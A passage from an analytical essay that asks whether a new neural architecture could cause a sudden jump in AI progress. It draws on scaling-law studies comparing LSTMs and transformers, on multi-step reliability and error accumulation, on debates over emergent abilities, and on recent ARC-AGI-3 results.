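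The interval around Ho and colleagues' 7.2× estimate is wide, but it still understates the uncertainty. A 4.6% cut in loss becomes a 7× gain only because the fitted curve is extremely flat, with an exponent of about 0.02 based on their coefficients. If the exponent were 0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues found, the same cut would be worth only about 2.6×. Ho and colleagues also calculated the gain for a training budget of 10^25 operations, although about 80% of their models with known budgets used between 4×10^17 and 10^22. At 10^22, their estimate is 6.6×, with an interval from 3.2× to 28.2×.

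A more basic limitation is that their formula multiplies a transformer's loss by the same constant, slightly less than one, whatever the model's size. This assumes that the loss of transformers and LSTMs falls at the same rate as they grow. If transformers' advantage grows with scale, as later experiments suggest, a single constant can't describe it. Ho and colleagues did try general versions of their model in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted the data about as well as the version they chose. The historical results are too noisy to show which version is right. Epoch AI warns in its summary that the model cannot reliably estimate the effect of specific innovations, which would include the transformer.

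Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of algorithmic progress had changed, by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year. They tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but the difference was small for the other cutoffs, and they concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speedup. Their test could easily have missed a smaller one, since they had few results from before 2017. The large difference at 2017 could also be due to chance, since with five cutoffs, one is fairly likely to stand out.

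They estimated how much parameters, algorithms and data each contributed to the improvement between pairs of models. Between an LSTM from 2016 and the transformer by Baevski and Auli, they attributed 79% of the improvement to the larger number of parameters, 21% to better algorithms of all kinds, and none to more data. If the same split applies to the 2018 jump on WikiText-103, most of that jump came from the size of the model.

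Size and architecture are hard to separate here as well. If the transformer made such large models practical, part of the 79% is due to it. That depends on how an equally large LSTM would have performed if trained for as long, and the benchmark record contains no such model.

### What the benchmarks could have detected

The smooth Penn Treebank line is evidence that the transformer caused no jump only if a jump would have been visible. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. An innovation worth 1.8 years of progress should then lower it by about 17%, for example from 54 to 45 on Penn Treebank. A change in the test procedure could lower it by almost as much. With dynamic evaluation, a model keeps learning from the test text as it reads, and this alone lowered the perplexity of the best LSTM of November 2017 from 54.4 to 47.7. A graph that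 mixes results with and without such methods could easily hide the whole effect of the transformer, or show a jump where there was none.

The small size of Penn Treebank makes this worse. A big network can nearly memorise a million words, so most of the progress on the benchmark came from techniques that prevent memorisation. This makes it a poor test of an architecture whose advantage is making better use of large models and datasets. It could have revealed an architecture that learns far more from very little text, but the transformer is not one.

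One Billion Word has plenty of text, but its sentences are in shuffled order. A model can't use the previous sentence to predict the next one, so the benchmark could measure better predictions within a sentence but not the transformer's ability to use distant text. Radford and colleagues suspected that the shuffling also explains why GPT-2 did so badly there, with a perplexity of 42.2 against a record of 21.8. The translation tasks have the same limitation because systems translate one sentence at a time. The translation results did show that the transformer took less compute to train, because Vaswani and colleagues reported training compute next to scores, which few language modelling papers did.

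WikiText-103 consists of whole articles, so a model benefits from using text that appeared thousands of words earlier. This made it the most suitable of the three language modelling benchmarks for detecting the transformer's advantage, and it also showed the biggest jump. Ho and colleagues note that tests with more than about a thousand tokens of context may favour transformers, and that they did not control for this. Their 7.2× figure is an average over tests that suit the transformer to very different degrees.

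The best systems on SQuAD had passed the human score of 91.2 before BERT, so a model twice as good at reading might have gained only a few points.

A jump of ten years or more, the minimum AI Impacts uses, would have been obvious on almost any of these benchmarks except SQuAD. At the 2014–2018 rate, it would have taken the Penn Treebank score from about 54 to about 15. The record is good evidence that no such jump occurred between 2017 and early 2019, but weak evidence against a jump of one or two years, and one of about that size did appear where conditions suited the transformer. No one could have told from these scores whether the transformer's advantage would grow with scale, because a steeper scaling curve looks like an ordinary improvement until someone trains much larger models.

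The writer Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in comments on the Yudkowsky–Christiano discussion, arguing that a smooth trend is a stack of S-shaped curves, one for each technique, and that progress stops if the next technique doesn't arrive. On this view, LSTMs might have levelled off soon after 2018, and the trend line stayed straight because the transformer took over in time. The transformer could therefore have been indispensable to the trend without ever putting performance above it.

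Another commenter replied that if techniques arrive independently of one another, the more powerful one should sometimes come first and push results far above the trend line. The commenter's possible answer was that the growth of each technique depends on something external, such as the available compute. The transformer fits this answer fairly well, since its best results came as developers began to spend much more on training.

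Choosing between these accounts requires knowing how fast language models would have improved without the transformer. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate this by repeating their analysis on the other architectures alone. In their central estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.8 months, almost the same as for all models together. But the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, and a negative halving time means that algorithms were getting worse. The data are therefore compatible with LSTMs either keeping pace or having stopped improving.

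## Architectures that gain more as compute grows

Historical results can't show how well LSTMs would have done with the compute budgets that transformers later received, but researchers can estimate this by training both designs at a range of sizes and comparing how fast their losses fall as the models grow. Gundlach and colleagues did this with small models, and their results suggest that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. If so, the size of the jump from a new architecture depends on how much compute is available when someone finds it.

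### Shifting the curve and steepening it

A new architecture can shift the scaling curve, so that a model reaches any given loss with, say, a third of the compute. The old and new curves are then parallel lines on logarithmic axes, and the gain is 3× at every scale, from a student project to the largest developer's models. A new architecture can also steepen the curve, in which case the lines diverge and the gain grows with the amount of compute.

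Suppose the reducible loss is a·C^(−α) for the old architecture and b·C^(−β) for the new one. The compute-equivalent gain f(C) is the factor by which the new design can cut the budget C and still match the old one:

b·(C/f)^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

Solving for f gives:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every value of C. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with C for as long as the two curves hold. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks as C grows and eventually becomes a loss. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

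The two lines cross where f(C) = 1. Below that budget, the architecture with the steeper curve is the worse of the two.

The function f measures a saving. To estimate a jump, one needs to know what happens when developers spend the whole budget C on the new design. Let g(C) be the factor by which they would have to multiply the old design's compute to get an equally good model:

g(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α−1)

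If the exponents are equal, f and g are equal. Otherwise, g is larger than f at any budget above the crossing point, because the old design's curve is flatter and it needs a larger increase in compute to close the same gap.

### Measuring the slopes of LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on the same web text: LSTMs, modern transformers, and what they call "retro" transformers, which use older versions of four components. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, which is tiny by current standards. For each family, they tried eight learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) at 11 sizes and worked out how the best rate changed with size. They then fitted a power law to the best losses at compute budgets of at least 10^16 operations.

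| Architecture | Coefficient | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. The second figure seems to rely on some extrapolation, because the coefficients in the table imply that an LSTM needs about 8×10^17 operations to reach 4.4, while the largest LSTM in the experiment, at 40 tokens per parameter, used roughly 10^17.

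Gundlach and colleagues extend the lines further and estimate a gain of about 77× at 2017 compute levels and 352× at the 2023 level, which they put at 1.3×10^22 operations. The 352× figure is for an early-style transformer whose developers follow Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice and spend too much of the compute budget on parameters and too little on data. Correcting the split gives a further 3.7× gain. Judging by the coefficients, the 2023 estimate corresponds to g, not f.

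Most other changes brought only small gains. Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing each word's position, gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. Normalising the signal before each layer instead of after it gave 1.87×, and the Adam optimiser gave 1.67× over plain gradient descent. Together, the four components that separate the modern transformer from the retro one gave only 1.33×, and they barely changed the slope. The researchers account for a total gain of 3,360× between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer contributed 72% of it.

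These results suggest that smooth trends in efficiency could also come from one old discovery and steadily rising budgets, without a steady stream of new ideas. The latest transformers in the study become about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but only because their budgets grow. Their gain over an ordinary transformer trained on the same budget stays constant at 2×. If budgets stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too.

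Other writers still repeat different figures from earlier versions of the study. Epoch AI cites 6.3× and 26× for the experiments and over 20,000× for all changes combined at 10^23 operations. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives 28×, 91× for 2017, and 21,400× in total by 2025 in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). The study's current total is for the smaller 2023 compute budget, which explains part of the difference.

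### Doubts about the LSTM's slope

The 2023 estimate extends the LSTM's line by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues checked how much this matters by making the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller, while holding fixed the loss measured at 10^16 operations. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. In each case, the transformer and the better split between parameters and data accounted for most of the progress.

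The statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than 25% of the gap. A bigger worry is that the LSTMs may not have been trained as well as possible. The researchers took most settings from a 2017 recipe for strong LSTMs, but one of these, dropout (a technique that prevents memorisation), was badly wrong for their data. Turning it off lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also used a fixed batch size (the number of texts processed per training step) and passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes, and that finding good settings for transformers took the field years.

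If tuning gets worse as models grow, the scaling curve looks too flat. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) saw their larger recurrent language models begin to fall short of the power law, and larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* by Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) argues more generally that every measured scaling law depends on a search over training settings, and that a better search could alter the law substantially if models of different sizes respond differently.

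Bad tuning can also hide a real difference in slope. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested a modified transformer with a steeper curve than the standard one. When they used the standard transformer's settings for the modified one, its loss at one size rose by only 0.008, but its advantage in slope disappeared.

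Some studies have found that architecture doesn't affect the slope. Hestness and colleagues trained LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, a rather different recurrent design, on up to 40% of the One Billion Word text. Loss fell with an almost identical exponent in both, about 0.066. They concluded that better architectures shift the curve without steepening it. But all of their language models were recurrent, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of replacing recurrence with attention.

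Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) did include transformers in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*. They trained translation models of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs and compared a full transformer with a hybrid that had a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder. The same scaling exponent fitted both, so a constant factor of extra data makes up for the weaker design. This is better evidence against a difference in slope, though half of the hybrid was a transformer, and translating single sentences gives a model little distant text to use. The researchers say they don't know whether the finding would hold for very different architectures.

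Both studies also measured how loss falls with more data, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured how it falls with more compute. Two designs can learn equally well from extra data but need different amounts of compute to do so.

Other results support a difference in slope. According to Chen and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers improve faster than LSTMs as they gain parameters, because they make better use of long contexts. Gundlach and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens, so they may have underestimated this advantage. They also cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs in modelling speech sounds. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reports that building the symmetries of physical space into networks that predict the forces between atoms changes the exponents for parameters, data and compute.

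The translation results offer a rough check on the 77× estimate for 2017. The estimate is close to the 61-fold saving over a 2014 system, but far above the saving of at least sixfold over the best recurrent system of early 2017. It probably overstates the jump developers saw that year, because it compares the transformer with a plain LSTM instead of the best alternative available.

### Steeper curves in newer designs

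Chen and colleagues tested whether changes to the transformer can steepen its curve further. They tuned each design separately and trained it at several budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. Their most successful design starts training with a shallower network, then copies its middle layers partway through and trains the copies separately. Its gain over a standard transformer rose from 1.30× to 1.55× across that range. To test the fitted curve, they trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters on eight times the largest budget used for the fit, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. Gundlach and colleagues have no comparable check on their LSTM line.

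This curve is only slightly steeper. Chen and colleagues project a gain of 2.7× at 10^25 operations, which is about five months of progress if effective compute grows by 12× a year. By contrast, the retro transformer's g roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Whether a steeper curve can cause a jump therefore depends on how much the exponents differ.

Mixture-of-experts models are a more important test because many leading developers use them. These models replace part of each layer with many parallel subnetworks and send each token to only a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain as a constant 2×, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought argues that the gain is probably larger and grows with scale. It cites estimates of 7× at 10^22 operations from *Towards Greater Leverage* and 20× at 10^20 from the scaling laws of Krajewski and colleagues. The gain grows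 with scale in both sources, but their estimates of its size conflict badly, since the larger one is for the smaller compute budget.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue from theory that such changes should not affect the exponents. In their account, three general features of large language models determine how fast loss falls. The first is the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities. It slows learning as predictions become confident, so this part of the loss falls with the cube root of training time. The second is that the network must store more concepts than it has dimensions. The third is that many layers tend to do similar work, so extra layers mostly average out errors. Together, these features make reducible loss fall with the sixth root of compute. Architecture then affects only the coefficients, and Liu and Gore expect this to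 hold for mixture-of-experts models unless those models change the underlying mechanisms.

The sixth root is an exponent of 0.167, close to the 0.154 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Gundlach and colleagues found much lower exponents. Liu and Gore suggest that models early in training follow a flatter law that depends more on the data, so the slopes of very small models may not hold for large ones. That would make the extrapolation to 2023 unreliable, although the different text and tokenizer could also explain some of the gap.

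A jump is still possible under Liu and Gore's theory. They call it a hypothesis and expect that other classes of network with better exponents exist. An architecture that avoided one of the three bottlenecks could belong to such a class. Chen and colleagues' results may be a small example, since one of their changes is meant to stop deep layers from contributing less and less.

### Finding the transformer in 2023

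Suppose nobody had invented the transformer before 2023, and developers had kept increasing their LSTM budgets by the historical 4.1× a year. On the fitted curve, an LSTM trained with 1.3×10^22 operations has a loss of about 3.2, or a perplexity of 25. An early-style transformer trained on the same budget, with a gain of 352×, would have a loss of about 2.8 and a perplexity of 16. LSTM developers would have needed another 4.2 years of budget growth to match it.

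Growth in compute alone is the better rate for converting the gain into years here. The rate used for earlier conversions, 12× a year, would make the gain worth only 2.4 years, but it includes 3× a year from better software. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of that software improvement came from the transformer, which this imaginary world doesn't have.

The table uses their coefficients to estimate the gain from the switch at other compute budgets. It assumes that developers split each budget well between parameters and data, which is why the gain near 2023 levels is higher than 352×.

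| Budget (operations) | LSTM loss | Retro transformer loss | Saving f | Gain g | g in years of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.72 | 7× | 14× | 1.9 |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.77 | 22× | 62× | 2.9 |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 3.14 | 70× | 280× | 4.0 |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.73 | 220× | 1,300× | 5.1 |

The jump grows with each year the discovery is delayed, but quite slowly. As long as budgets grow at a steady rate, each year of delay adds β/α − 1 years to the jump, which for these two architectures is 0.33 years, or about four months. A six-year delay, from 2017 to 2023, would add two years.

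If someone finds the architecture early, the same advantage mostly appears as faster progress. Compute grows 4.1× each year, and because the transformer's curve is steeper, that growth improves it as much as a 6.5× increase would improve an LSTM. Progress is then a third faster, and the gap widens over many years without a sudden jump. If someone finds the architecture late, there is a jump first and faster progress afterwards. The jump only brings developers to where an early discovery would have taken them.

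The 2023 case probably overstates the jump. LSTMs process text in order, so developers might never have built ones large enough to use 1.3×10^22 operations. Developers would also have kept improving LSTMs, and recurrent networks with attention might have captured part of the transformer's advantage. Even ignoring these points, the jump is about four or five years of progress, well short of the ten that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. It would still be several times larger than any jump in the benchmark record around 2017.

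### Whether a large gain could go unnoticed

Forethought agrees that delay can make a discovery more powerful, so that an idea worth 3× today might be worth 100× later. But it argues that a long delay is unlikely, because the idea also becomes easier to find as its advantage grows. In its example, researchers in 2026 who had never seen a transformer could build a terrible one and still notice the improvement, because it might be 100× better than an LSTM, even if a good one would be 1,000× better. At small scales, a promising design may lose to an older one that people have spent years tuning. With more compute, its advantage exceeds the effects of tuning, so researchers need less judgement to recognise it.

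This argument is convincing for the transformer. According to the fitted curves, its gain was already 14× at 10^16 operations, and Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight processors of a type released in 2017. The argument is less convincing for an untried idea, because a large gain helps people recognise a good architecture only after they have built it.

Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a method could make small models worse and large ones better. A hypothetical architecture could have a curve steeper than the transformer's by the same ratio as the retro transformer's is steeper than the LSTM's, but overtake the transformer only at 10^21 operations. In a test at 10^20, it would do no better than a transformer with less than half the compute, and most researchers would drop it. At 10^26, roughly the size of the largest training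 runs according to Forethought, it would increase effective compute 44×. That is a jump of a year and a half if effective compute is growing 12× a year.

The jump would be much smaller if developers noticed the architecture soon after it overtook the transformer. Suppose a 3× gain is enough to convince them to switch. The new design would reach that gain at about 3×10^22 operations, and switching then would bring only about five months of progress. Forethought's argument favours smooth progress because, as budgets rise, new ideas become worthwhile one after another, and researchers adopt them while their advantage is still modest.

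Researchers could also find the architecture before it overtakes the transformer by comparing how quickly the two improve with compute. The new architecture would be about ten times less efficient than a transformer at 10^18 operations but only about two times less efficient at 10^20, so anyone who trained it at several sizes would see it catching up. They would have to tune it properly at each size, as Chen and colleagues did, and keep funding a design that had lost every comparison so far. Developers who can afford to test unproven designs at 10^21 operations or more would not have to extrapolate from smaller runs.

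## How a small gain in loss can produce a large gain in capability

The gains from better architectures described so far are mostly reductions in loss, which matter only if they make models more capable. One way a small reduction can do this is by making each step of a task slightly more reliable. If the task has many steps and any mistake ruins it, the chance of finishing can rise sharply.

### Reliability over many steps

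Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. Its chance of getting them all right is p^50. At 95% per step this is 8%, and at 99% it is 61%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to give the length of task, H, that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Success on 50 steps | Steps completed half the time |
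|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

When accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

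Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% cuts the error rate to a fifth. If one token decides each step, the loss on these decisive tokens has to fall from 0.051 to 0.010, the negative logarithms of 0.95 and 0.99. This barely changes the average loss if the decisive tokens make up a small part of all text. But if their loss falls only in proportion to the reducible loss on everything else, the improvement would take about 40 million times the compute at the scaling exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, or about 40,000 times at the steeper 0.154. In that case, with the 0.093 exponent, an architecture with a 10× compute-equivalent gain would raise success on the 50-step task only from 8% to 13%.

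Reliability on long tasks has improved much faster than this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), METR found that the length of tasks models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the number of steps grows with a task's length, the error rate per step would have to halve every seven months. If effective compute grows 12× a year, seven months of growth lowers reducible loss by only 13–20%. Models have therefore improved at the decisive steps much faster than at predicting text in general, or have become better at recovering from mistakes. Training on tasks probably explains much of this.

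### Mistakes that cause or correct other mistakes

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that one mistake doesn't affect the chance of another, and that no mistake can be repaired. If mistakes cluster, average accuracy is a poor predictor of success on long tasks. A model that gets every step right on 95% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest also has an average accuracy of 95%, but it completes 95% of 50-step tasks instead of the 8% the formula predicts.

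Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having answered every turn correctly by turn 15.

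Accuracy fell over time partly because the models' earlier mistakes stayed in their input. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes at turn 100, and adding more wrong answers made them do worse. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct record but still got worse after a faulty one. This effect doesn't change the chance of a run with no mistakes, but it matters when a task can still succeed after a mistake, because the first one makes others more likely. A small gain in reliability can then have a second benefit, since fewer early mistakes lead to fewer later ones.

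Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models trained to think before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether or not the earlier answers were wrong. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Under the formula, GPT-5 makes one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet makes one in about 1,900. Both models would score above 99.9% on a test of single steps, even though GPT-5 can handle tasks five times as long.

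Error correction weakens the effect of small gains in accuracy. If a model notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes, 95% accuracy per step has the same effect as 99%, and the model completes 61% of 50-step tasks. Raising its accuracy per step to 99% then increases the completion rate to 90%. That is still a useful gain, but much smaller than the rise from 8% to 61% that the same improvement produces without error correction. Better error correction can do as much for long tasks as a large fall in loss.

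An agent's mistakes take time to fix, and some can't be fixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. An agent can rewrite faulty code many times, but it can't take back a message that someone has read. In the paper's main example, only two of 98 actions changed anything outside the system, and one of those sent a message to the wrong person.

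Long sequences are still difficult for the newest models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes. On one task, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. Its scores fell much less when it ran inside OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model also affects how quickly errors build up.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

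Researchers first debated sudden gains in capability in connection with scale, not architecture. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper collected published results for several families of transformers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2×10^22 operations, then their scores rose sharply. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at about 10^23 operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3–5×10^23 did far better.

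An ability that seems to need a new architecture may only need a lower loss. For example, GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its training objective or its architecture, in which each position only has access to earlier text. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic architecture and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

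Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these sudden changes come from how answers are scored. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, accuracy is roughly the per-token accuracy raised to the power L, as with multi-step tasks. For a five-digit answer, improving from 50% to 90% per digit raises the score from 3% to 59%. Over the same improvement, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5.

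"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. When GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact answers, their performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. Choosing a suitable metric also made image networks of several architectures appear to gain sudden abilities.

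More recent work has found the same effect in reasoning. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models. Those trained with fewer than 2×10^25 operations scored almost nothing, and scores rose sharply above that threshold. The last step of one type of problem was simple division, which the weaker models should have been able to do. The researchers therefore suggest that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

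Schaeffer and colleagues make a strong case that many sudden rises are predictable, but the rises still matter. For many uses the all-or-nothing score is the right one, because a payment with one wrong digit is a wrong payment. Their work supports the idea that smooth progress in loss can produce a sharp rise in useful performance. It also suggests that developers could predict such a rise by tracking the accuracy of individual steps.

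### Thresholds in loss

Some abilities do seem to start suddenly even when the metric is smooth. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained over 30 transformers with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested these models, along with partly trained versions of the largest ones, on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size and however long they had trained.

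On eight of the 12 sets, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, all exams or mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until loss reached about 2.2. The exams showed the same threshold when the researchers instead measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Another smooth measure, the Brier score, improved before that point, but only to the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. Changing the metric therefore doesn't remove every threshold.

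*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found something similar in small models trained on number sequences. Larger models learned to recall earlier sequences from fewer examples, but models of all sizes acquired a given ability at about the same loss.

A fall in loss from just above 2.2 to well below it could make an ability appear. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, though, scores rose gradually after loss fell below the threshold, so a small gain in loss would only begin to produce the ability. The 2.2 threshold is also specific to their text and tokenizer, and they warn that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

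Chance affects when an ability appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained copies of a network that differed only in their random seeds, then tested them on adding numbers of lengths not seen in training. The results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces the sudden appearance of abilities to models learning to attend to the right positions, which larger models do sooner on average. The researchers could bring out an ability before it would have appeared naturally by altering a few of the components that compute attention.

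These results don't rule out an effect specific to architecture, though such an effect is still a conjecture. A design that made useful patterns of attention easier to learn, or unnecessary, might make some abilities appear earlier than its average loss would suggest.

### Why many thresholds can add up to a smooth trend

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. It assumes that predicting text requires very many separate skills, that a model either has or lacks each one, and that models learn the most frequently used skills first.

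Suppose text calls for the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−z), and lacking a skill adds a fixed amount to the loss whenever the text calls for it. Once a model has learned the first n skills, the loss from all the missing ones is proportional to:

Σ (k > n) k^(−1−z) ≈ n^(−z) / z

Total loss follows a power law even though the model learns each skill all at once, because each new skill is too rare to change the total much. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same argument to explain why bigger models need more varied data, since model size and the amount of unique text both limit how many skills a model can learn.

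A small gain in loss may also matter because it can reflect many new skills. If z is 0.1 in the formula, cutting reducible loss by a fifth means learning about ten times as many skills. Most of the new skills are rare in ordinary text, but some may be valuable, such as a step in a specialised proof. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial data, but their evidence that language models learn this way is tentative. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports the power law of skills but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

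A total score rises smoothly only if the skills' thresholds are spread out and no single skill counts for much. A benchmark made up of the four difficult test sets from Du and colleagues would show a sharp bend, because all four share a threshold. A task that needs several skills together stays impossible until the model learns the last of them, so performance on it doesn't follow the average across those skills.

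A sudden advance across all abilities would show up in their average. Suppose models gain 1,000 abilities at an even rate over ten years, or about two a week. An index that weights these abilities equally would rise smoothly. If a new architecture brought a year of progress overnight, models would gain 100 abilities at once and the index would jump by ten percentage points. A smooth index is therefore evidence against a large general jump, but not against a sudden rise in one important ability.

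### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

A recent example of such a contrast is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to the April revision of its paper. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The foundation had already measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July, so the rise did not come from one model alone.

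The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at close to its usual pace. Epoch AI scores GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 and Astra at 167, a gain of about 16 points a year compared with a recent trend of 14. At that trend, the index would rise about seven points in the six months from March to September. A huge improvement on one benchmark can therefore occur alongside nearly ordinary progress across many.

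The harness alone can change the result a lot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% for the same model in a different harness, which kept its private reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in that harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level in the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the rules again, so better memory can help at every later step.

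This doesn't explain the whole rise, because the scores of 0.5% and 62.7% are comparable. There is also no basis for crediting the rise to a new architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) and alignment, and that list does not include a change of architecture.

### Whether the gain has to come from an architecture

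If capability depends on how far loss falls, the same drop in loss should help as much whether it comes from more compute, better data or a new architecture. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this claim with over 6,000 saved versions of language models. It compared transformers with Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. When trained on the same text, transformers and Mamba models with the same pretraining loss had almost the same loss on benchmark questions. Changing the training text affected the relationship between the two losses much more than changing the architecture did.

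The models the researchers trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters, and the researchers measured loss on the correct answers, not the share of questions answered correctly. Equal loss on short questions may not mean equal reliability over thousands of steps. Sinha and colleagues found a hint of this when Qwen3-Next, which combines attention with a recurrent component designed for long texts, did more consecutive additions than larger models that used only attention. But they did not train two models that differed only in architecture, so differences in training could also explain the result.

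On present evidence, any equally large gain in loss would have the same effect on capability, and a new architecture is special mainly because it could deliver the gain suddenly. This effect makes a jump look larger in percentage points, but doesn't increase the years of progress it represents. Suppose a 10× gain, equal to about 11 months of progress at 12× a year, moved every part of AI development ahead by 11 months. At METR's seven-month doubling rate, the length of tasks that models complete half the time would then roughly triple. Ordinary progress would produce the same large change 11 months later.

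If the architecture improved only pretraining, and errors fell in proportion to reducible loss, the model could complete tasks only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. To raise task length by several years' worth of progress at once, an architecture would need either a far larger gain in loss or a specific advantage in memory or error correction that might not show up in loss.

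## Whether competing researchers have already found the large gains

One argument against a sudden jump is that developers would already be using any architecture that offered a large, easily found gain. Its premises are that many able people are searching, that success brings enormous rewards, and that researchers can test ideas on small models with little compute.

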